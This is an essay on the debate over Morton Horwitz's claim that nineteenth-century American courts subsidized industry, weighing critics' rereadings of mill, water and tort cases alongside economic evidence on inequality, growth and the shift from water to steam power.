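Since the 1950s, historians have argued about whether courts subsidized industry by making landowners and workers bear costs that companies would otherwise have paid. Mrs. Sanderson, for example, had to accept acid water without compensation, while Atlantic Cement's neighbors were paid but had to accept its dust. Whether such decisions amounted to a subsidy depends partly on what the earlier law required and partly on how much money was involved, which nobody has calculated.

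### From Hurst to Horwitz

Legal historians before the 1950s mostly traced how one doctrine grew out of another. Willard Hurst, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, studied how law affected the economy instead. In *Law and the Conditions of Freedom in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (1956), he summed up that effect as "the release of energy". He argued that courts and legislatures helped people carry out private projects and often preferred an active new use of property to an older, passive one. He later found the same preference in Wisconsin's rules for rivers that carried lumber. In a line that Scheiber quotes, Hurst called productivity "the central test and validating canon".

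Hurst was revising the older view of the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, who had argued that the basic doctrine of American constitutional law was the protection of established property against the state. Corwin worked mainly from cases in which an owner resisted a legislature. His doctrine is little help in a dispute between two mill owners, where protecting one owner means restraining the other.

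In 1973 Scheiber extended Hurst's approach to eminent domain in an article on how American governments used their power over property to direct resources toward favored enterprises. Horwitz made a sharper argument about land and water in *The Transformation in the Conception of Property in American Law, 1780-1860* (1973). His book *The Transformation of American Law, 1780-1860* (1977) extended that argument to accidents, contracts and commercial law, and won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for books on American history. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, the historian Eric Foner wrote that the main difference between the two was that Hurst thought Americans broadly agreed on growth, while Horwitz saw a conflict that some groups won.

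Horwitz starts from an eighteenth-century idea of property as a right to be left undisturbed. After the Revolution, he argues, judges stopped treating the common law as fixed and began to shape it to encourage growth. Flaherty's (1978) review, which shares the title of Horwitz's book, *The Transformation of American Law, 1780-1860*, quotes the book's description of the new idea of ownership: "the power to develop one's property regardless of the injurious consequences to others". The new rules often excused owners who had been careful or whose work was useful, so the losses fell on people whom Horwitz calls "the weakest and least active elements in the population". Most of these rules were in place by about 1850. Judges then began to present law as a neutral system of logic, which hid the rules' effects and discouraged challenges to them.

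A court can subsidize a company without a vote by excusing it from paying for damage it causes. If a canal does $500 of damage to a farmer's field, a legislature could cover the loss by taxing 1,000 households 50 cents each, and the taxpayers could object. If a court instead rules that the canal company owes nothing, the farmer alone loses $500. Arnold (1977), in *Book Review. The Transformation of American Law, 1780-1860 by Morton J. Horwitz*, found the point that such rulings hide a political choice convincing.

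Horwitz thinks states relied on the courts because the alternative was a tax on property. Novick (1977), in *Review of “The Transformation of American Law, 1780—1860,” by Morton J. Horwitz*, objects that governments had other sources of revenue and that the book never says who made this choice. One of his examples, tariffs, is weak because the Constitution generally barred the states from taxing imports. But a state could have taxed liquor or legal documents to help a canal openly.

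Scholars later applied the thesis to other fields. In 2014, for example, the legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* that American judges and legislators had changed the law to help internet companies, as nineteenth-century judges had done for industry.

### How much the earlier law protected people

Courts could have subsidized industry by changing the rules only if the earlier rules were less favorable to it. Horwitz believes that people in the eighteenth century generally had to pay for harm they caused even if they had not been careless, and that nineteenth-century judges replaced this strict liability with negligence. Stephen Williams, in *Transforming American Law* (1978), and Peter Karsten, in *Heart versus Head* (1997), doubted that liability had been strict. So did Gary Schwartz, a historian of accident law. According to Wahl, Schwartz pointed out that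 the opinions Horwitz cites apply a negligence rule but do not show that it replaced a different one.

If a careful builder in 1780 was not liable when a falling beam injured a passerby, then a judge who excused a careful builder in 1840 did not take away an existing right to compensation. Williams asked why Horwitz had not compared similar disputes from before and after the supposed change.

That comparison is difficult because, as Flaherty notes, very few judicial opinions survive from the colonial period, so historians can often find out who won but not why. Arnold adds that eighteenth-century judges had few occasions to state legal opinions because they exercised very little control over juries. A jury that made a wagon driver pay for running someone down may have thought that every such driver should pay, or only that this one had been reckless. The gap in the evidence weakens Horwitz's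 starting point but does not prove the opposite.

The earlier law on land and water, which historians know better than the law on accidents, was mixed. Seven colonies had mill acts before independence, and in *Howard v. Mason* a Connecticut court let a farmer take water from an old mill to enrich his soil. William Nelson studied colonial Massachusetts statutes on ferries, roads, fires, fish and mill dams, and concluded, in a passage Scheiber quotes, that "private property served community needs first and individual convenience second". A Massachusetts farmer of 1780 lacked much of the protection that Horwitz describes, because the legislature had given mill owners the power to flood his meadow in 1714.

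Nuisance law fits Horwitz's argument better. Under Blackstone's rule, a lead smelter that killed a neighbor's corn had to move, however useful it was. In 1795 New Jersey's chief justice let the owner of an existing mill keep a stream from his neighbor without showing any loss. After 1795 a landowner had more to lose in New Jersey than in Massachusetts, so a single account of American law before 1800 is likely to mislead.

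Nelson also thought that Massachusetts law became friendlier to both private owners and business after the Revolution. This fits poorly with a simple account of landowners losing legal protection, since business owners and farmers both held property.

### Whether judges began to make policy

Arnold accepts that judges came to think of themselves as making policy, but he doubts Horwitz's explanation. Horwitz argues that the Revolution taught Americans that law comes from the will of the people, so judges felt free to change it. Arnold would have expected the opposite, because judges who believed this might have left changes to elected legislators.

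Flaherty also doubts that colonial judges followed precedent strictly. They had no published American decisions to follow, and many English reports were unreliable. A judge who thinks he is discovering existing law also has good reason to reject an earlier decision as a mistake, which Blackstone allowed. Colonial judges may therefore have had considerable freedom, and Flaherty suspects that some used it to serve economic purposes.

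The mill cases still show a change in style. Ten years after Kinsey told a New Jersey jury to ignore harm, Livingston of New York openly argued for "competition and rivalry" on a river. But Kinsey also had an economic reason. He wanted to reward the first investor, while Livingston wanted to let a second one compete. The judges' policy had changed, and they may also have become more open about having one.

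Wahl argues that to prove deliberate redistribution, Horwitz would have to show that judges conspired to bring it about. This standard is too strict, because judges who moved in the same circles and admired canals could have favored developers without agreeing to do so. Foner's criticism is more moderate. He notes that the book suggests an alliance between lawyers and merchants but does not explain why judges acted as they did, or exactly who belonged to the "commercial and entrepreneurial" interests they served.

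Novick points out that many judges were planters or farmers. Roger Taney, for example, was an ally of Andrew Jackson and had little sympathy for northern industry. As U.S. chief justice, Taney wrote the 1837 *Charles River Bridge* decision, which refused to protect a Boston toll bridge from a competing one. Horwitz treats the case as a victory for new enterprise, including railroads. Novick doubts that Taney meant to help railroads, which were still modest businesses. Even in the 1850s, railroad investment was only about 2 percent of national output. A judge might well have disliked monopolies without planning for industrial growth.

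Judges also did not always like the rules they applied. Wahl notes that Parker disliked the Massachusetts mill act when he enforced it in *Stowell v. Flagg*. Parker's opinion in *Callender v. Marsh* is better evidence for Horwitz's argument, because Parker interpreted the constitution himself and left a householder to pay for damage from the city's street work.

Some economists explain legal change without relying on judges' motives. According to this argument, which Wahl summarizes, a wasteful rule costs people more than an efficient one, so they keep challenging it in court until a better rule replaces it. The argument works only if a lawsuit is worth its cost to the people the rule hurts. Suppose a rule saves one factory $1,000 but costs twenty farmers $100 each, or $2,000 in total. If a lawsuit costs $300, the factory would pay to defend the rule, but no farmer would sue alone to overturn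 it.

### Six cases reread

Horwitz relied mostly on cases from a few northeastern states, and Wahl complains that he gave little explanation of how he chose them. She also thinks he often quoted dicta, a judge's side remarks, instead of looking at who won. To test his readings, she went back to decisions that he himself had called turning points or leading cases. They include these six on mills and water:

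| Case | Who sued | First award | Final award |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Palmer v. Mulligan* (1805) | Older mill against newer mill | $0 | $0 |
| *Steele v. Western Inland Lock Navigation* (1807) | Landowner against canal company | $50 | $50 |
| *Stowell v. Flagg* (1814) | Landowner against mill | Damages | $0, but could claim under the mill act |
| *Platt v. Johnson & Root* (1818) | Older mill against newer mill | $25 | $0 |
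| *Cary v. Daniels* (1844) | Upper mill against lower mill | $400 | $300 |
| *Blood v. Nashua and Lowell Railroad* (1854) | Sawmill against railroad | $900 | $200 |

Three of the six cases set one mill owner against another. Wahl argues that these cases, whatever their effect on the law, did not move money from farmers to industrialists. This is a strong objection to Horwitz's description of the losers as weak and inactive, since one of them, Palmer, ran two mills and brought in hundreds of logs. But it does not refute all of Horwitz's thesis, because a rule that helps a new mill against an old one may later help a factory against a farm.

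Wahl's clearest correction of Horwitz concerns *Steele*. A woman sold land for a canal at a price appraisers had set. She later complained that poor maintenance was flooding ten acres she still owned, though witnesses thought it was only two or three. Horwitz used the case to show that courts treated the sale price as covering damage to a seller's remaining land. According to Wahl, the court said this only of flooding that was foreseeable at the time of the sale. It held that the canal company also owed damages for its later neglect, and it upheld the woman's $50 award.

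In *Blood*, the evidence favors Horwitz more than Wahl acknowledges. A sawmill owner had floated logs past the railroad's property for at least forty years when the railroad built a new bridge. Referees awarded him $50 because the remains of the old bridge blocked his logs, $200 because the new bridge slowed the water leaving his mill, and $650 because moving logs had become harder. Shaw allowed only the $200. He reasoned that the right to navigate the stream belonged to the public, so one man could not collect damages for its loss.

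Wahl stresses that the sawmill owner did recover something, and says he could have bought the railroad's land if floating logs past it mattered so much to him. It seems unlikely that a sawmill owner could have bought out a railroad. Horwitz had written that the more people a public improvement harmed, the more often courts used the doctrine of public nuisance to deny payment. This owner was denied $700 of his $900 in that way.

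Excluding *Stowell*, for which the table gives no amount, the plaintiffs initially won $1,375 and kept $550, or 40 percent. The figure is little evidence about the law in general, because there are only five cases, and in four of them the defendant was challenging an award, which the court could confirm or cut but was unlikely to raise. Still, it fits poorly with Wahl's conclusion that any redistribution went mostly in the opposite direction to the one Horwitz claimed.

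Horwitz and Wahl both overstate what the court decided in *Platt*. Horwitz says that *Palmer* and *Platt* made the relative efficiency of two uses the main test of a legal injury. But Thompson asked only whether the upper mill had held the water longer than its machinery needed, not which mill was worth more. Wahl says that Platt lost mainly because he failed to connect his loss to his neighbors' conduct, and that the delay was trivial. But the upper gates had stayed shut for nearly three days while Platt's mill stood idle, and Thompson ruled against him because all owners had an equal right to use the stream.

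Dicta also matter more than Wahl suggests. A historian who recorded only who won *Tyler v. Wilkinson* would miss Story's definition of reasonable use, one of the most influential passages in American water law.

Horwitz and Wahl disagree about the economics of *Stowell* as well as the law. Horwitz claims that the mill act let a mill owner destroy land worth far more than the benefit he received. Wahl doubts that anyone would do so when he had to pay for the damage. She is right if juries valued the damage correctly. If flooding is worth $40 a year to a mill owner and costs the farmer $50, a correct award makes the flooding unprofitable. But if the jury awards only $30, the mill owner gains $10 by flooding the land, while the farmer loses $20.

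Wahl worries that basing future payments on the first year's damage could tempt a mill owner to flood more land later. The act partly addressed this by letting the farmer ask for a new jury. It also required mill owners to pay damages, so Foner's review is wrong to say that they gained a right to flood land without paying. Landowners got nothing mainly when they failed to claim in time or when a different rule applied.

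### Two neighbors or a whole river

Rose (1990), in *Energy and Efficiency in the Realignment of Common-Law Water Rights*, explains the river cases without assuming that judges favored one class of owner. She links fixed rules to disputes that two neighbors could settle by bargaining, and flexible rules to dams that affected everyone downstream. Wahl takes up this explanation and adds that judges had to consider people who were not in court. If New York had given Palmer a firm right as the first user, every old mill on every crowded stream would have had the same right. People might also have rushed to build poor mills early, just to control a river.

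The cost of making agreements can decide whether a useful dam gets built. Suppose a dam would bring its owner $200 a year more than it costs everyone downstream, and each agreement with a neighbor costs $20 in legal fees and lost time. The owner can easily afford to negotiate with one neighbor, but agreements with fifteen would cost $300, so he would give up even if every neighbor were reasonable.

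This explains *Cary* better than Horwitz does. He reads the case as Shaw letting mills avoid paying their own costs, but Shaw made the owner of the newer dam pay.

Rose's theory explains the Massachusetts mill act less well. One farmer and one mill owner could often have bargained over a meadow, so her theory would predict a firm rule, yet the legislature took away the farmer's power to refuse. Rose was explaining judge-made law, though, not statutes. A pond could also cover several farms, but the act treated a pond the same whether it covered one farm or twenty.

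Her theory also explains why a court might let an upstream mill hold back water, but not why the mill below should receive nothing. A judge could have allowed the new mill to operate and made it pay for the idle days. That rule would have kept a single stubborn owner from blocking new mills on a crowded river, without leaving the older mill to bear the loss. A defender could reply that a jury would have had to value small losses at every mill downstream, and that the trials might have cost more than the losses. That is plausible for a delay of a few hours but less convincing for Platt's three days, since a jury had already put a figure on his loss.

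### Neutral language

Horwitz ends his argument with the rise of legal formalism, the habit of treating law as a closed system in which judges reach answers by logic alone. He thinks it spread after 1850 because the groups that had gained from flexible law wanted to keep their gains. In Flaherty's summary, these groups had used judges to redistribute wealth and did not want anyone else to do the same. Foner adds that the campaign for written legal codes, which began as an attempt to limit judges' power, ended up freezing the law at the point when it best suited commerce. Novick calls the chapter on formalism the weakest in the book and objects that Horwitz can explain nineteenth-century judges who still professed natural law only by treating them as insincere.

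The proposed dates for when judges stopped reasoning openly from economic needs do not fit property cases well. Earl was still doing so about exploding boilers in 1873, Clark about mine water in 1886 and Neil about copper smelters in 1904, long after judges had supposedly stopped. Thompson presented his ruling in *Platt* as settled principle in 1818, when judges were supposedly at their most openly creative.

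Other examples support Horwitz better. In 1877 Gray followed precedent and kept Parker's rule on collapsed buildings because Massachusetts landowners had relied on it for so long, which left the losses where Parker had put them. But Gray's reasoning would justify keeping any long-standing rule, including one that restrained industry.

### Who lost, and whether growth repaid them

Arnold thinks the law probably redistributed some wealth, but he questions how much wealth moved and whether the losers were weak. Only landowners could lose land to a flood, so the poorest people had little to lose from most changes in property law. They could still lose from accident law, because anyone can be injured.

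Novick notes that many of the disputes in Horwitz's book were between different kinds of property owners. Planters often owned the canals that crossed their neighbors' land, and George Washington promoted several. It is hard to say which class gained when one landowner's canal flooded another's field.

The fellow-servant rule is a clearer case. It usually barred employees from recovering damages from their employer for injuries caused by a coworker's carelessness. Foner describes a decision, also discussed by Horwitz, in which a court denied damages to an injured railroad worker partly on the ground that railroad wages were higher than average and so already paid for the risk. Arnold thinks the wages may have done so. That depends on whether workers knew the risk and could have found safer jobs, and a court cannot establish either just by asserting it.

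However, Novick follows the legal scholar Roscoe Pound in tracing the rule to an 1837 English case about a butcher's overloaded wagon, not a factory. Many of the judges came from landowning families and had no obvious reason to help manufacturers. The rule's origin is evidence against a plan to help industry, although a rule invented for someone else's benefit can still serve industry.

The broader reply to Horwitz is that growth may have left even the losers better off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. A change passes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners never compensate them. Suppose a pond brings a mill $400 a year and costs a farmer $40. The change is a Pareto improvement if the mill pays the farmer the $40, but passes only the Kaldor-Hicks test if it pays nothing. Arnold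 believes that nineteenth-century law almost certainly passed the Kaldor-Hicks test and perhaps came close to Pareto improvement.

Wahl also writes that Horwitz would have to show that the losers had less than they would have had under some other law, not merely a smaller share of a larger total. This is a fair demand for a claim about whole classes, though it is often easy to meet for individuals. If cheaper cloth saved every household $2 a year, a farmer who lost $40 of hay without compensation was still $38 worse off.

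The argument from growth also conflicts with another of the critics' arguments. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining costs nothing, people will put land and water to the same use whoever has the legal right to decide. Novick concludes that liability rules may not have mattered much for expansion, and he finds it hard to see why changing them should redistribute wealth. But the rule still determines who pays whom, since a farmer can sell a mill owner permission to flood his meadow only if he has the right to refuse.

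If Coase's conditions held, the same mills would have been built under either rule, so there was no extra growth to compensate the losers. The growth argument therefore depends on cases where bargaining would have failed. Such cases were probably common on crowded rivers but less so where a dispute involved only one mill and one meadow, or one builder and one house.

### Reading every appeal

Gary Schwartz avoided choosing cases to fit a thesis by reading every nineteenth-century appeal in New Hampshire and California on torts (civil wrongs such as accidents and nuisances). He published the results in 1981 and later studied Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina. According to Open Casebook's notes on the dispute, he rejected the claim that courts favored major industries. Karsten likewise found that injured people who sued for negligence faced no new "roadblocks and hurdles".

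According to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Wahl cites, the courts in Schwartz's cases even held companies to higher standards of care than individuals. Novick had similarly noticed that courts made railroads take great care of their passengers but often excused them when sparks set fire to a farmer's haystack. He supposes that passengers mattered more to the companies' finances, though he gives no figures. If so, the courts relieved railroads of only the smaller cost, though a farmer who lost his hay would still have had reason to complain.

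Schwartz's method is much less vulnerable to selective quotation than Horwitz's, but its scope is narrower. New Hampshire's decisions can show whether American law changed between 1780 and 1850, at least for the years with published opinions, but California's cannot, because it became a state only in 1850. Tort appeals also leave out much of what landowners complained about, such as payments under a mill act or compensation for a regraded street.

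*The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a later commentary on his work, concludes that he mostly read the record correctly but that the principle of liability for fault was less firmly established than he thought. Another weakness of appeals as evidence is that, like Rosen's forty-six pollution cases, they exclude anyone who settled, gave up or never sued. A rule could therefore look generous in the case reports while most injured people received nothing.

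### Government outside the courtroom

Several critics think Horwitz concentrated on the wrong part of government. In *The People's Welfare* (1996), the historian William Novak described a country full of regulations on markets, gunpowder, liquor, disease and public roads. Scheiber calls the evidence impressive but doubts that regulation was as dominant as Novak claims. He is harsher on Horwitz, whose book covered eminent domain but almost no other public law. He thinks this omission made Horwitz's thesis look stronger than it was.

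One of Novak's examples shows that merchants could suffer uncompensated losses too. During New York's great fire of 1835, the city blew up buildings to stop the flames. Under the relevant statute, it paid for the buildings but not their contents. A merchant who lost his stock this way was in much the same position as Callender after his street was lowered.

Regulation does not refute the subsidy thesis, however. Rules about storing gunpowder protected neighbors from explosions, but they did not compensate farmers for lost hay. Laws requiring fish passages came closer to refuting it, because they made mill owners bear a cost for the benefit of people upstream.

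Novick's argument about legislatures is a stronger objection to the claim that judges subsidized industry. He found little evidence that courts had created a subsidy, and noted that Horwitz does not estimate how much businesses saved. Legislatures made the plainest subsidies, which were grants of public land and the mill acts. But judges decided how broadly the mill acts applied. The Massachusetts court, for instance, extended them to a woolen company's distant reservoir.

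Novick also claims that under the new market-minded law, courts increasingly required compensation when the state took property. This is true of land the state formally took, but the owners in the street cases from Boston to Brooklyn got nothing.

### Wealth, growth and steam

Wahl reports that inequality changed little, though one might expect it to have risen if the law had moved a great deal of wealth to industry. The economic historian Lee Soltow found that the distribution of wealth was fairly stable from 1790 to 1850, especially in the South, and that the proportion of poor people stayed roughly constant until 1860. He also measured inequality in house values with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). It fell from 0.643 in 1798 to 0.39 in 1970, but those dates are too far apart to show what happened before the Civil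 War.

The disputed transfers could easily be too small to show up in national figures. Suppose 1,000 farmers each lost $100 a year to mills and canals in a state whose residents earned $100 million a year. Their total loss would be $100,000, or a tenth of 1 percent of the state's income. That would barely affect a measure of inequality, though it might ruin some of the farmers. The national figures are still evidence against a claim that courts transformed the distribution of wealth nationwide.

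Growth rates are also inconclusive. Most estimates that Wahl cites put annual growth before the Civil War, presumably per person, between about 0.5 and 1.5 percent. Over sixty years, the lower rate raises income by about 35 percent and the higher one by about 144 percent. Some economists think growth sped up after 1820, and others think it slowed in the 1840s. Wahl sees no sudden burst of growth, which one might expect if the law had strongly favored entrepreneurs. She concedes that this cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown under different rules.

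*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence on how flour and lumber mills moved from water to steam power. The economists transcribed the surviving census records of individual manufacturers for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880, and linked mills from one census to the next. Their main data set has about 80,000 observations from 689 counties. They compared counties where rivers offered plenty of power with counties where they offered little, allowing for differences such as hilliness and the amount of water.

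Mills turned to steam sooner where water power was scarce, and their output grew faster there. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills. Owners who had already paid for dams and channels were reluctant to abandon them, and small new mills kept choosing water because steam engines were too expensive to buy and run for a small output. Some of those mills later grew, but by then they too had waterworks they were reluctant to abandon. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and that about 90 percent of this cost came from money spent on waterworks that could not be recovered.

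These findings complicate the idea that helping water mills helped growth. If a mill act made water power cheaper, it may have encouraged more owners to choose water, delaying the move to steam. Hornbeck and colleagues think each mill's use of steam made it easier for nearby mills to adopt it, for instance by spreading knowledge of how to run the engines. An owner who chose water ignored that benefit to others. A law that favored water could therefore have enriched mill owners at the expense of farmers and still slowed local industry.

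The study also suggests how much a neighbor might have demanded from an established mill. For a mill that took in $6,000 a year, the estimated switching cost would be about $1,000. Its owner would also have had to buy an engine and fuel, so he might have paid considerably more than $1,000 to keep his water. A neighbor who could stop the mill could have bargained for part of that amount, but the mill acts took this opportunity away.

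Only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. A ruling that helped mill owners in 1850 therefore helped many people who soon left the business, though the benefit may have lasted in the price of their land and water rights.

### What historians have not measured

No study has compared what juries awarded flooded landowners with what the landowners lost. Wahl considers this the main unanswered question about the mill acts. To answer it, a historian would have to match awards in county court files with the sale prices or tax values of the same meadows before and after the flooding. Private settlements would be harder to trace because some may have left no record.

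Mill owners may have paid too little or too much for the damage they caused. If 1,000 meadows each suffered $40 of damage a year, mill owners would have underpaid by $4,000 a year if juries awarded an average of $36, and overpaid by the same amount if the average was $44. New Hampshire added 50 percent to its assessments in 1868, perhaps because legislators thought ordinary awards were too low or wanted to make forced sales easier to accept.

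Even perfectly accurate awards would leave out what landowners could have earned by selling their consent. Estimating that amount would require knowing what each mill would have paid for water, which depended partly on what steam power would have cost. Historians could look for evidence along the Massachusetts border with Connecticut, since Connecticut had no mill act until 1864. If dam builders on the Connecticut side regularly paid farmers more than the hay was worth, the difference would roughly measure what the Massachusetts act took from farmers across the border.
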